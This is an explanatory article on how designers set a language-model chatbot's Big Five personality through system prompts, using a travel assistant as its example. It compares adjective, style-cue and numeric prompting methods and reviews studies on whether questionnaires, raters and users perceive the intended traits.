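# Setting a chatbot's personality by prompt, and whether users perceive it

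## System prompts, personality traits and three ways to measure them

The designer of a chatbot that runs on a large language model can set its personality by describing it in words. Suppose a designer at a travel company writes that the assistant is "extremely energetic" in the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before any conversation starts. A customer then plans a trip with the assistant without seeing those instructions. To check whether the setting worked, the designer could give the assistant a personality questionnaire, have someone else read the conversation and judge the assistant's personality, or ask the customer. These three measures can give different results, and much of the research on chatbot personality examines how much they differ and why.

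### What a system prompt is

The designer's instruction goes in the system prompt, the text that a developer gives a language model before the user's first message and that applies throughout the conversation. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, place the system prompt at the top of a hierarchy, so the model should follow it when a user's message conflicts with it. In their example, the system prompt forbids copyrighted content, and the model refuses a user's request for a picture of Mario and Luigi. The company that trained the model sets basic rules, the business that deploys it adds instructions for its own service, and some products let users add their own instructions with the least authority.

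Users can rarely read a chatbot's system prompt, because most providers keep it confidential and instruct the model not to reveal it. Some providers publish part of the text. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for each current Claude model and leaves the other versions unpublished. The published version applies in some chats with web search turned off.

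Commercial system prompts already describe a chatbot's character. Companies can change these prompts overnight without retraining the model, which is a large part of the appeal of setting personality this way. In July 2025, xAI rewrote the prompt of its Grok chatbot several times within a week. Neumann and colleagues document that one of the deleted lines had given Grok "a fantastic sense of dry humor".

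The personality prompt is the part of a system prompt that describes the chatbot's traits, and the task prompt is the part that gives it a role and a job. For the travel assistant, "extremely energetic" is in the personality prompt and "help the customer plan a trip" is in the task prompt.

A prompt can give a chatbot a character by describing its traits or by giving it a biography. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), a model turns a person's sex, age, education and income into a description of 120 to 150 words that starts with "Your name is" and covers hobbies, occupation, family and life goals, with personality as one detail among many. Personality is also one detail among many in *Implicit Behavioral Alignment of Language Agents in High-Stakes Crowd Simulations* (2025), where one of eighty simulated civilians is Robert Chen, a 45-year-old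 maths teacher and former engineer. His profile lists "Analytical, patient, methodical, dry humor" in a single field, next to his goals, communication style and backstory. A biography like this may well produce a more lifelike speaker, but it also makes it hard to tell why users perceive a trait. If they find Robert Chen organised, the reason may be the word "methodical", the model's associations with engineers, or the users' own associations.

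A third option is to name a famous character. *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation* (2026) examines whether adding personality information helps agents imitate fictional characters. A famous name also draws on whatever the model has read about the character, and a user who recognises Sherlock Holmes has not necessarily noticed that the speaker is low in agreeableness. Trait descriptions avoid these associations and let a designer change one quality without changing the name, job or history, so they suit experiments. In *Vibe Check* (2025), for instance, 150 people planned a trip with an assistant whose prompt set all its traits to low, medium or high, with 50 people for each version.

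### The Big Five

Researchers who write personality prompts mostly choose traits from the Big Five, the standard trait model in psychology. It sums up many of the differences between people in five broad dimensions: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. A trait is a consistent tendency in how a person thinks, feels and behaves, and everyone falls somewhere on a scale from low to high.

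The trait names vary. Neuroticism is the reverse of emotional stability, and *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)* (Soto and John, 2017) renames it "negative emotionality" because "neurotic" still sounds clinical in everyday speech. The paper also renames openness "open-mindedness", since people outside psychology tend to think "openness" means sociability, when it refers to a person's mental life. The older names remain common in work on chatbots.

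Each trait covers several narrower ones, which psychologists call facets. The scoring guide UC San Diego provides for one short version of Soto and John's questionnaire divides extraversion into sociability, assertiveness and energy level, and agreeableness into compassion, respectfulness and trust. "Extremely energetic" therefore describes at most one of extraversion's three facets. An assistant could be very enthusiastic but unassertive, letting the customer make every decision.

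The examples below are invented, and show how each end of each trait might look in the travel assistant.

| Trait | High end | Low end |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Greets the trip with excitement and keeps proposing more to do | Answers in a line or two and waits for the next question |
| Agreeableness | Sympathises over a cancelled flight and adjusts the plan willingly | Calls the customer's plan a bad one and brushes off objections |
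| Conscientiousness | Sets out each day with opening times and checks the total against the budget | Offers a loose list of ideas and overlooks the budget |
| Neuroticism | Fills its replies with apologies and warnings about missed connections | Meets a cancelled flight with a calm list of alternatives |
| Openness | Suggests an experimental theatre in an unfamiliar district | Keeps to the best-known sights |

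Some of these behaviours show only in certain situations. A chatbot can sound excited in the first line of a chat, but it can hardly show calm under pressure unless something goes wrong, and a customer can notice that it has forgotten their budget only if they mentioned one.

### How a questionnaire turns ratings into a score

Personality questionnaires consist of short statements, called items, that a person rates for agreement. The *BFI-2-XS*, a version of Soto and John's questionnaire short enough to use after a ten-minute chat, has 15 items, including "is full of energy" for extraversion and "is reliable, can always be counted on" for conscientiousness. According to UC San Diego's guide to the scale, each trait has three items, and answers run from 1 ("disagree strongly") to 5 ("agree strongly").

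Some items point the other way. For neuroticism, agreeing with "tends to feel depressed, blue" should raise the score, and agreeing with "is emotionally stable, not easily upset" should lower it. The scorer reverses the second kind by subtracting the rating from 6, so that a 5 becomes a 1 and a 4 becomes a 2, and then takes the average of the three items:

neuroticism = (rating 1 + rating 2 + (6 − rating 3)) / 3

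If a customer gives the travel assistant a 3 and a 2 on the two ordinary items and a 4 on emotional stability, which is reverse-scored as a 2, the score is (3 + 2 + 2) / 3, or about 2.3.

The reversed items guard against acquiescence, the tendency of some people to agree with nearly everything they read. Soto and John explain that this tendency cancels out on a scale with equal numbers of ordinary and reversed items. The shortest form has three items per trait, which cannot be split evenly, so the tendency cancels only partly. The scores are also coarse, because a customer who changes one answer by one point shifts the trait score by a third of a point. Researchers therefore look at averages over many users and give little weight to any single rating.

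### Intended, self-reported, expressed and perceived traits

With a scoring method, the designer's question can be split into four parts. The first is the intended trait, which is the trait and level the designer wrote into the prompt. In this example, it is high extraversion, expressed as "extremely energetic". Researchers don't measure the intended trait, because the designer chooses it. They measure the other three, each from different material.

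The self-reported trait is the score a chatbot gets when it answers a questionnaire about itself. In *Can LLM "Self-report"?*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared 500 chatbots with different personality prompts. They gave the model each chatbot's personality description, told it to respond accordingly, and asked it to rate each item from 1 to 5. The method is quick and needs no users. But the model has the trait words in its prompt while it answers, so one described as "extremely energetic" can give "is full of energy" a 5 by matching the phrases, without doing a task such as planning a trip or talking to a customer.

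The expressed trait is what raters or text analysis find in the chatbot's replies. In a pre-study for *Robots with Attitudes* (2025), participants read a finished chat between a person and a chatbot and rated the chatbot on a ten-item Big Five questionnaire. The agreeable chatbot averaged 5.00 for agreeableness and the non-agreeable one 2.38, so the difference was clear from the text. Participants also rated the agreeable chatbot as more conscientious (5.5 against 4.33) and more emotionally stable (5.39 against 3.33), so a prompt about one trait can also raise scores on others.

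The perceived trait is the score users give the chatbot after talking with it themselves. It is based on much the same kind of text as the expressed trait, but users write half of the conversation and read the replies while trying to get something done, whereas a transcript reader can focus on the text.

The perception gap is the difference between the intended trait and the perceived trait. To measure it, someone must first assign the intended trait a value on the rating scale. Suppose the designer equates "extremely energetic" with a 5 and customers rate the assistant 3.8 on average, a gap of 1.2. Interpreting that gap requires comparing the rating with one for a deliberately unenergetic version. If customers rate that version 3.7, the prompt has made almost no difference that they can detect. If they rate it 2.0, the prompt has worked well, and the gap reflects customers' reluctance to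 use the ends of the scale.

A prompt meant to make a chatbot seem energetic can fail at two points. The model may not write energetic replies, or it may write them and the customer may not perceive them as energetic. A designer who has only the customer's rating cannot tell which happened and will not know whether to rewrite the prompt. Separately measuring the trait expressed in the replies helps to locate the problem.

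Some disagreement between measures is normal even for people. Zou and colleagues cite a 2007 meta-analysis in which self-ratings on the Big Five correlated with ratings by others at only 0.36 on average, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Both ratings may be partly right, since people know things about themselves that their acquaintances never see. A chatbot's self-report is harder to defend on that ground. Designers give a chatbot a personality for the sake of the people who talk with it, so if it rates itself "energetic" on a questionnaire and its users disagree, the users' view should count for more.

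### Why people see a personality in a computer at all

Asking users to rate a program's personality makes sense only if they form an impression of one, and they did so long before language models. ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, used predefined scripts to imitate conversation. By the early 1990s, the communication researcher Clifford Nass was running experiments on people's social responses to machines. Nass (1992), in *Computers Are Social Actors*, reported that even people with plenty of computer experience judged computers by social rules, such as the rule that praise from others is more valid than praise of oneself. The title became the name of the general claim that people apply to computers the social rules they apply to each other.

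Three years later, Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) ran the experiment closest to the travel assistant. In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, 48 people worked through a problem-solving task with one of two computers. The "dominant" computer made assertions and gave commands, displayed high confidence and always went first. The "submissive" one asked questions and made suggestions, displayed low confidence and went second. Both gave the same information, and the researchers had programmed every response in advance.

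Participants rated the dominant computer as significantly more dominant and the submissive one as significantly more submissive. They saw no significant difference between the two in friendliness or competence, though with only 24 people per computer, the experiment could have missed a modest one. The result for dominance is clearer, and Nass and colleagues concluded from it that a few cues of style are enough to give a computer a personality in the eyes of its users, without artificial intelligence or natural language processing. Participants also liked the computer better, and were more satisfied with the interaction, when its personality resembled their own.

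### Why open conversation is harder to control

The researchers in the 1995 experiment wrote every line and varied only the style, so they could trace a difference in ratings to a difference in wording. The travel company lacks this advantage. Much of the later chatbot research kept similar control over the conversation by using hand-written rules or a hidden person who played the chatbot. Nine of the 56 studies surveyed in *How should my chatbot interact?* (Chaves and Gerosa, 2020) used the hidden-person method, known as Wizard of Oz.

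With a personality prompt, the designer gives up that control. The designer writes a description, and the model writes the sentences in response to whatever the customer types. One customer asks for a packing list and another wants to talk through a fear of flying, so two people who rate the same assistant have read different texts. There are also no hand-written rules to inspect when the result looks wrong. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* guide says that the output of the company's models is non-deterministic, and that even two snapshots from one model family can respond differently to the same prompt. Researchers can reduce the randomness, but they cannot make participants type the same messages.

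Other influences can strengthen or weaken a prompt's effect. In *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) trace a chatbot's character to its training data, its fine-tuning and its developer's published principles as well as to the system prompt. They observe that popular chatbots mostly share one default persona, the friendly and helpful assistant, so an instruction to be rude has to work against that default, while an instruction to be kind reinforces it. OpenAI also tells ChatGPT users that a saved preference for serious, professional replies may override or mute the personality they have picked from the menu.

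Finally, the persona may not last. Ghosh and colleagues cite 2024 research in which models drifted noticeably from their assigned persona within roughly eight turns. Newer models may keep to their persona for longer, and drift is less likely in short conversations. But a ten-minute chat lasts about eight turns, and the customer fills in the questionnaire at the end, when they best remember the latest replies, which are the most likely to have drifted.

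## How a personality prompt is written

So far the travel company's designer has written two words, "extremely energetic". Researchers usually write more, to cover the rest of the trait and to control how strongly the chatbot shows it. They have tried lists of adjectives, directions on wording and tone, and numerical scores.

### Lists of adjectives

Adjective prompts draw on the lexical hypothesis, the idea that a language contains words for the most important differences in personality. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg compiled a list of 70 trait adjectives, each of which research ties to one end of a Big Five trait, such as "silent" for low extraversion and "talkative" for high extraversion.

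In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) turned this list into a prompt. They matched the adjectives to the traits and facets of the IPIP-NEO, a 300-item personality questionnaire, and a specialist in psychological testing added words where the list had gaps. This produced 104 adjectives in 52 pairs.

A qualifier then sets one of nine levels. For "silent" and "talkative", these run from "extremely silent" through "very silent", "silent" and "a bit silent" to "neither silent nor talkative", then up four matching steps to "extremely talkative". The prompt repeats the same qualifier for every adjective. Level 7 has no qualifier, so its sample prompt for extraversion reads "I'm extraverted, energetic, talkative, bold, active, assertive, and adventurous". A short biography comes before the adjectives, with lines such as "I like to remodel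 homes". Serapio-García and colleagues rotated 50 of these biographies so that the results would not depend on any one of them.

Each prompt combined one of five traits, set at one of nine levels, with one of 50 biographies. This gave 2,250 prompts, and each model answered the full questionnaire under every one. In eleven of the twelve models, the self-reported traits followed the intended levels closely, with an average rank correlation of at least 0.80. A value of 1 would mean that higher levels in the prompt always went with higher scores. GPT-4o's median extraversion score rose from 1.02 at the lowest level to 4.90 at the highest, on a scale of 1 to 5.

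A rank correlation doesn't measure how much the scores change, though. Mistral 7B Instruct, a much smaller model, also reached 0.80 for extraversion, but its median score rose only from 2.32 to 3.10. A designer who asked that model for a very shy assistant and a very outgoing one would get two that both described themselves as fairly average.

Setting all five traits at once was harder than setting one. Serapio-García and colleagues tried all 32 combinations of "extremely high" and "extremely low", but did not test the middle levels this way. In Flan-PaLM 540B, the largest Google model they tested, the average distance between the low and high scores shrank from 3.67 points with one trait in the prompt to 2.53 with five. For agreeableness in the smallest Flan-PaLM model, it shrank from 1.75 points to 0.64. Extraversion held up best across the Flan-PaLM models, perhaps because everyday language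 has many ways to express it.

They also checked whether the adjectives changed anything besides questionnaire answers. The largest model from each of four families wrote social media posts under the same 2,250 prompts, and a text-analysis program estimated the writer's personality from the posts. The correlation between the intended and estimated trait levels averaged between 0.68 and 0.82, depending on the model. This is good evidence that the adjectives affect the writing. However, the researchers chose social media posts partly because they offer many opportunities to express personality, and a chatbot has fewer when it is finding a hotel.

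A peer-reviewed version of the work appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. The models tested are old, but control generally improved with size, so newer ones probably follow adjective prompts at least as well.

### Adding directions on style

An adjective such as "energetic" describes an assistant's personality but not how it writes. Hasibur Rahman and Smit Desai developed Trait Modulation Keys to specify both, and used them for the trip-planning assistant in *Vibe Check*. They wrote two short texts for every trait at each of three levels (low, medium and high). The Personality Key describes the trait, and the Style Cues Key gives directions on wording, tone and punctuation. A full prompt contains one pair of keys for each of the five traits.

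The printed example of the Personality Key, for high agreeableness, begins "You are trustful, kind, considerate, and warm" and continues with ten style cues. These include softening suggestions with phrases like "You might consider" and asking permission before correcting the customer. Rahman and Desai based the cues on research into how people's personalities show in their language. They added the cues because traits from earlier personality prompts had come through unevenly in ordinary writing tasks, such as a blog post.

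Rahman and Desai needed a different source for the medium level because psychologists have many words for the ends of a trait but hardly any for the middle. They based the medium descriptions on studies of how people with average or flexible traits behave.

Rahman and Desai then tested the keys with the 20-item Mini-IPIP, a short Big Five questionnaire. GPT-4o answered it under all 243 combinations of five traits at three levels. They divided the 1-to-5 scale into three equal bands, with medium running from 2.33 to 3.67. Scores fell in the intended band for 1,122 of the 1,215 trait settings, or 92.3%.

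All 93 misses came from the 405 medium settings, a third of the total, so the miss rate at that level was 23%. The misses were small, all within half a point of the band. The all-medium assistant that Rahman and Desai later gave to users did better than the medium settings as a whole. In 40 repeated runs, 180 of its 200 trait scores landed in the medium band.

The perfect record at the high level partly reflects GPT-4o's default personality. When Rahman and Desai gave it the questionnaire without a personality prompt, it already scored in the high band on four of the five traits. Its agreeableness score was 5.00 in all 30 runs, so a prompt for high agreeableness could not have raised it. The low settings are a harder test because they mostly work against the model's default, and GPT-4o passed every time.

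The questionnaire also doesn't test the style cues, because GPT-4o answers each item with a number, which has no tone or punctuation. The results would probably have been much the same with the Personality Keys alone.

### Numbers and trait vectors

A designer can also give the model a score for each trait. *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (Cho and Cheong, 2025) calls this method Big5-Scaler. For each trait, the prompt has a sentence about people who score high on it, followed by the chatbot's own score. For example, people with high extraversion are "outgoing, enthusiastic, and enjoy social interactions", and the chatbot's extraversion is 8 out of 10. A short version of the prompt has one such pair of sentences for each of the five traits, a longer version has one for each of 30 facets, and a third combines the two. The format suits an interface where sliders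 set the scores.

To test whether the numbers in the prompt affected questionnaire scores, Cho and Cheong raised one trait from 0 to 90 in steps of ten while holding the other four at 50. They used three open models and two questionnaires. Most correlations between the number and the resulting score were above 0.85, but the method sometimes failed. For example, with the short prompt, Llama 3 8B's openness scores on one questionnaire had no reliable relation to the number.

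Even when the correlation is high, the errors can be large. Cho and Cheong gave the models 50 random profiles, with all five traits varying, and compared each requested score with the score from the questionnaire. The best configuration, Phi-4 with the short prompt and a 10-point scale, had a typical error of about 21 points out of 100, or roughly 0.8 of a point on a 1-to-5 questionnaire. They also tried scales of 25, 50 and 100 points, but the 10-point scale gave the smallest error in six of the nine pairings of model and prompt version. A designer who writes "73 out of 100" is therefore unlikely to get a more exact result than one who writes "7 out of 10".

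The results were weaker still in conversation. Pairs of chatbots with different random profiles talked for 20 turns, and another model judged which showed more of a trait, or whether they were equal. Guessing would be right a third of the time, and the judges' average accuracy was between 35% and 47%. Some of the random profiles must have been similar, which makes the comparison hard. Even so, the personality was much less visible in conversation than the questionnaire correlations suggest.

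Prompting for high neuroticism can fail. When Cho and Cheong told the small model Alpaca-7B that its neuroticism was 100 out of 100, it scored 2.73 out of 5 on neuroticism, below the 3.01 it scored with no personality prompt. They suspect that safety training discourages models from expressing anxiety or anger. Not all models have this limit, at least in questionnaire answers, since GPT-4o reached a median of 4.60 with the adjective prompt.

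Njifenjou, Sucal and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Trait-based Personality Simulation in Conversational LLM Agents*, also start from numbers but turn them into descriptions. Their trait vector holds a value between 0 and 1 for each of five traits. A fixed rule labels values below 0.34 as low, values from 0.34 up to 0.67 as moderate, and anything higher as high. The prompt then gives the label, the exact value and a set sentence for that level. Values of 0.7 and 1.0 therefore produce the same label and sentence, and differ in the prompt only by the number given.

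The sentences describe a customer-service agent at a French telecoms company, and several of them mix personality with job performance. The highly extraverted agent is sociable but "often spends too much time chatting" and fails to solve the problem efficiently. The highly open agent is creative but lacks a structured approach, which sounds more like low conscientiousness. If customers find the extraverted agent inefficient, that may be because the prompt describes it as inefficient, not because it is extraverted.

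Njifenjou and colleagues tested three profiles, called good, bad and moderate. The good agent had the maximum value on every trait except neuroticism, where it had zero, and the bad agent was the opposite. Nine volunteers talked with the agents, which ran on Llama 3.1 8B, and rated each trait from 0 to 1. The average squared difference between the assigned and perceived values (the mean squared error) was 0.155. This is only slightly below the 0.17 or so that a rater would have scored by always answering 0.5, assuming the three profiles were equally common, though Njifenjou and colleagues call it relatively low. When plotted, the ratings formed visible clusters by profile, so people could tell the agents apart better than they could place each trait on the scale.

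The method also transferred poorly to other models. Model judges rated conversations in which other models played the agent and Llama played the customer. The judges' errors rose to between 0.208 and 0.223, compared with 0.084 to 0.130 when Llama played both parts. A prompt that works on one model may need rewriting for another.

### The same travel assistant in four versions

Suppose the travel company wants an assistant with very high extraversion. The wording in this table is invented but follows the pattern of each method.

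| Method | What the designer writes | What the prompt leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Adjectives with qualifiers | "I'm extremely extraverted, extremely energetic, extremely talkative, extremely bold" and so on | How any of this should show in a message about hotels |
| Trait Modulation Keys | "You are outgoing, lively and assertive", with cues such as "Open with an enthusiastic reaction" and "Suggest one more activity" | Which activity to suggest, and what to do when a cue does not suit the moment |
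| Big5-Scaler | A sentence about extraverted people, then "Your extraversion score is 10 out of 10", with a 5 for every other trait | What a 10 looks like in writing, and how it differs from an 8 |
| Trait vector | Extraversion 1, all other traits 0.5, which the rule turns into "Extraversion is high (1.0): talkative and sociable" and four moderate descriptions | Whether the exact value adds anything to the word "high" |

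Suppose a customer writes that the airline has cancelled their flight and they will lose their first day in Lisbon. The adjectives fit several replies. A bold assistant could take charge and lay out a new schedule, and a talkative one could chat about everything they still have time to see. Both replies are extraverted, and the model might write either.

The style cues narrow the choice, but here they call for an enthusiastic opening, which would be tactless. The model must either ignore the cue or annoy the customer. Cues work best when the designer has foreseen the situation. For instance, the sample cues for high agreeableness include one for customers who disagree.

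In the numerical version, the problem may come from a trait the designer did not care about. Models are very agreeable by default, so setting agreeableness to a neutral-looking 5 out of 10 amounts to requesting less warmth than usual. The assistant might become less sympathetic as well as livelier. The designer could leave out the other four traits, as Cho and Cheong did in one of their tests, and accept the model's defaults for them.

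The trait vector carries the same risk, because its moderate sentences also replace the defaults. The table omits the original sentence's mention of too much chatting. A designer who copied the whole sentence would be prompting the assistant to be slow to rebook the trip.

### One trait or all five

A chatbot can still score high on traits that its prompt leaves out. Rahman and Desai measured four models without a personality prompt, and all four scored at least 4.6 out of 5 for agreeableness and at least 4.0 for openness and emotional stability. A prompt that mentions only extraversion will therefore usually produce an assistant that is extraverted and also very kind, curious and calm. That may be what a travel company wants, but in an experiment it means the results apply to extraversion in a kind and calm chatbot and might differ in a rude one.

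An advantage of single-trait prompts is that their effects are easier to trace. When Serapio-García and colleagues changed one trait, the scores for the other four stayed fairly steady. Of the untargeted traits, conscientiousness and neuroticism changed the most, but less than when they were targeted.

A prompt that covers all five traits lets the designer set the whole personality, but with less control over each trait. The designer must also choose which combinations to use. In their user trial, Rahman and Desai moved all five traits up or down together, with neuroticism reversed as emotional stability. They argue that this is realistic because the traits tend to rise and fall together in people, though only weakly to moderately. But if users prefer one version, the comparison cannot show which trait made the difference.

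### Extremes or middle levels

Extreme settings are the easiest to produce and detect, which makes them attractive for research. If users cannot tell an "extremely" talkative assistant from an "extremely" silent one, there is little point in testing subtler versions. Extreme settings are less attractive to companies, because few customers want a travel assistant with an extreme personality. In the trial of Trait Modulation Keys, users rated the medium version most favourably.

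The methods are also least reliable in the middle of a trait's range, partly because of the wording. "Neither silent nor talkative" rules out two kinds of behaviour without describing a third. A model could follow it by always writing replies of average length, or by alternating between long and short ones. Both might score 3 on a questionnaire, but a customer would probably find the first assistant steady and the second odd. Trait Modulation Keys tries to solve this with behavioural descriptions, but they still missed the target band in nearly a quarter of cases.

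Chittem, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *SAC*, argue that the Big Five's broad dimensions and the lack of a mechanism for adjusting intensity prevent fine control. The complaint about intensity seems too strong for single traits, because the larger models followed nine levels well. It fits better when a prompt sets all five traits, since models then missed some targets even with three levels.

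### Adjectives or style directions

Style directions give the designer more control over what the customer reads and make failures easier to diagnose. For example, it is much easier to check whether an assistant asked permission before correcting a customer than to judge whether it was "considerate".

The same precision makes study results harder to interpret. If a prompt calls for exclamation marks and users rate the chatbot as extraverted, the study shows that users associate exclamation marks with extraversion, but not that the model can turn the idea of extraversion into suitable behaviour, which is what an adjective prompt tests. Trait Modulation Keys combine a description with specific cues, so a user study that includes only the full prompt cannot separate their effects. Testing a version with the Personality Keys alone would be a simple way to separate them.

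### When the task prompt gets in the way

The personality prompt and the task prompt can conflict. Rahman and Desai anticipated this, and their prompt makes the personality the first priority and the trip planning the second. But their task rules, which are the same for every version of the assistant, still determine much of its behaviour.

One rule requires every reply to end with a short emotional reaction, which suits an extraverted assistant but not a reserved one. Under other rules, the assistant must take the customer through fixed steps, with a confirmation after each and a time-stamped itinerary at the end, so it will look fairly organised even if its personality prompt describes it as careless. The assistant also may not give prices, so even the most conscientious version cannot add up the cost of the day and compare it with the customer's budget. These rules probably make the low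 and high versions more alike than their questionnaire scores suggest, especially in conscientiousness.

Njifenjou and colleagues used a task prompt to instruct the model not to act like a conventional customer-service agent and to make its personality stand out. This should make the traits easier to notice. But few companies would put such an instruction in a real product, so the results may overstate how noticeable the same personality would be in normal use.

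Their prompt also gives conflicting instructions, asking for a short sentence each time but describing the highly extraverted agent as talkative. In the sample conversation they print, the agent follows the personality description rather than the length instruction. When a customer in a hurry asks for a Netflix subscription, it talks for several sentences at a time about special offers and its favourite films.

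## What the prompt changes in the chatbot's replies

A language model writes a reply piece by piece, and each piece depends on all the text before it. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, express this as a function of three inputs:

reply = f(persona prompt, conversation so far, latest message)

The function f is the trained model. The designer controls only its first input, the personality prompt, and after a few exchanges the conversation is usually much longer than that prompt. Training also gives the model a default manner, which determines whatever the prompt leaves unspecified.

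### From trait words to sentences

In human writing, words like "energetic" tend to appear near lively speech, so putting them in the prompt makes lively wording more likely. *PersonaLLM* (Jiang, Zhang and Cao, 2023) found signs of this in stories written by models given Big Five personas. The stories showed language patterns that also mark those traits in a collection of human writing.

Suppose a customer tells the travel assistant that they land in Lisbon at 2 pm on Friday and asks what to do with the rest of the day. These invented replies show how two personality prompts might change the answer.

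| Personality prompt | Reply |
|---|---|
| Extremely energetic and talkative | "Lisbon on a Friday, lovely! Drop your bags and head straight up to Alfama for the view, then wander down to the river for dinner. You'll love it! Shall I book a table with live fado, and are you up for a late bar afterwards?" |
| Extremely quiet and reserved | "You could perhaps walk around Alfama, which has a good view. There may be time for dinner by the river afterwards." |

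Both replies recommend the same view and riverside dinner. The first is twice as long and has exclamation marks, emotion words ("lovely", "love"), direct commands, questions and an unprompted offer to book a table. The second has none of these and hedges with "could perhaps" and "may".

Customers can read more than one trait into the same feature of a reply. Hedging may sound shy, anxious or polite. Rahman and Desai used the hedge "You might consider" as a cue for high agreeableness. The offer to book a table can seem energetic, kind and well organised.

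An instruction about how a chatbot should express itself can also change what it talks about. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (Nagao, Terao and colleagues, 2026) includes two conversations between a character called Alice and a chat partner called Mary, both played by models. Each conversation starts with Mary asking what Alice is in the mood to talk about, but Alice's prompt asks for expressions "as emotional as possible" in one and "as rational as possible" in the other.

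The emotional Alice replies that she feels overwhelmed and lonely. By her third message she describes thinking that no one would notice if she disappeared, and the conversation ends with breathing exercises. The rational Alice helps Mary rank her tasks for Monday and ends by setting the agenda for two progress checks. The prompt mentioned neither loneliness nor work. The model supplied a subject that suited the style, and Mary's replies developed it. A travel assistant has less influence over the subject because the customer chooses it, but small differences in its first reply can still lead to different conversations.

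### The pull of the default character

The friendly, helpful default is clearest when models' scores are compared with people's. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports the questionnaire scores of three OpenAI models, on a scale of 1 to 5 and averaged over 20 runs, alongside averages for people.

| Trait | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | People |
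|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.58 | 4.68 | 4.69 | 3.98 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.06 | 4.12 | 4.69 | 3.55 |
| Extraversion | 3.78 | 3.15 | 3.10 | 3.18 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.66 |
| Neuroticism | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.11 | 3.04 |

The two newer models are about as extraverted as the average person, so a prompt can make them much more or much less extraverted. On the other four traits, all three models are closer to the socially desirable end.

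Much of this character seems to come from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) compared models before and after that training. The trained assistants described themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic, and their Big Five answers varied 40% less.

In a study from Mainz, Sophie Körner, Sarah Osterholz and Boris Egloff looked for the default character in written answers as well as in questionnaire scores. The study appeared in *Scientific Reports* in November 2026, and Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* summarises the results. The researchers asked 70 people and seven models, including ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3, to describe their own personalities in German. Both groups rated questionnaire items and answered open questions about their interests, their hopes for the future and how they behave under stress.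 Each model answered ten times, which gave 70 chatbot texts to compare with the 70 human ones.

The models gave fairly stable answers from one run to the next, and presented themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than the people did. Ten human raters who then read the texts tended to score the chatbots higher than the people on every trait examined, especially emotional stability. So the default character shows in the writing too, at least when a chatbot writes about itself. However, 70 texts from seven models are less varied evidence than texts from 70 people, and a self-description invites more favorable self-presentation than a question about hotels does.

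People wrote more about leisure, feelings and relationships than the chatbots did, while the chatbots used more time expressions and function words, such as articles and prepositions. Raters said they recognised the chatbot texts by their length and their stilted, technical or analytical language. A designer who wants a warm assistant may therefore need to ask for more personal wording, even though the model scores high on agreeableness.

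Prompting a chatbot to show a low level of a trait is harder than prompting it to show a high level. In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) gave personas to five open models and had GPT-4o judge most of the models' output. Unless the persona suggested otherwise, the models came across as happy, conscientious, agreeable and open. They had trouble staying antagonistic or careless when the prompt called for it.

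A personality prompt may change what a chatbot does even less than it changes how it sounds. In *The Personality Illusion*, persona prompts shifted the models' questionnaire answers in the intended direction but had little or inconsistent effect on their behaviour in tasks. For example, a travel assistant described as careless might sound scatterbrained but still produce a well-planned itinerary.

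### How role and style compete with the trait prompt

The travel assistant also has a role, and its task prompt may specify a tone. Nagao and colleagues measured how much a trait prompt matters when a chatbot is also given a role and a style. They used six personality settings: one with no trait, and one for the high end of each Big Five trait. The extraversion prompt, for example, described the speaker as "active, assertive, energetic, enthusiastic, outgoing, and talkative".

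They combined these with three roles (chat partner, electronics salesperson and customer) and three styles (emotional, rational and unspecified). For each of the 54 combinations, GPT-5.2 produced 20 ten-turn conversations in English and 20 in Japanese, for a total of 1,080 per language. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rated the expressed traits from 1 to 5. No people took part in the conversations or the ratings.

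In plain chat with no style instruction, most prompts for a trait raised the score for that trait. The rise was clearest for openness and neuroticism, and smaller for conscientiousness and agreeableness. The table gives effect sizes (omega squared) across all the English conversations. Each one estimates the share of the variation in a trait's scores that comes from one factor. The rest comes from combinations of factors and from chance.

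| Expressed trait | Trait prompt | Role | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 31% | 25% | 4% |
| Conscientiousness | 7% | 9% | 41% |
| Extraversion | 21% | 19% | 27% |
| Agreeableness | 12% | 7% | 40% |
| Neuroticism | 68% | 8% | 5% |

The style instruction affected how conscientious and agreeable the chat partner seemed far more than the trait prompt did. With no trait in the prompt, the rational style made the chat partner seem more conscientious but less extraverted and open. The emotional style made it seem more agreeable but less conscientious and less emotionally stable. The scoring instructions may partly explain these results, because they listed "structured responses" as a sign of conscientiousness, and a rational style tends to produce those. Even so, a designer who wants an organised assistant should probably specify how to lay out a reply as well as calling the assistant organised.

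The role mattered most for openness. When Nagao and colleagues left the style unspecified, role accounted for 42% of the variation in openness and the trait prompt for 25%. Chat partners seemed more open than salespeople or customers, probably because a conversation about buying a microwave gives little opportunity to show curiosity. Salespeople and customers seemed more conscientious than chat partners even without a trait prompt.

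The effect of the conscientiousness prompt depended on the chatbot's role. This interaction accounted for 20% of the variation, more than the prompt (13%) or the role (17%) alone. Extraversion showed no such interaction, so its prompt added a similar amount in every role. For agreeableness, the prompt explained only 5% of the variation and the role 8%.

The salesperson role also made different personalities look alike. When Nagao and colleagues plotted the full trait profiles, the salespeople with different prompts clustered tightly, except for the neurotic ones. The travel company's assistant is more like a salesperson than a chat partner, so a personality that stands out in casual conversation may be hard to notice once the assistant starts booking hotels.

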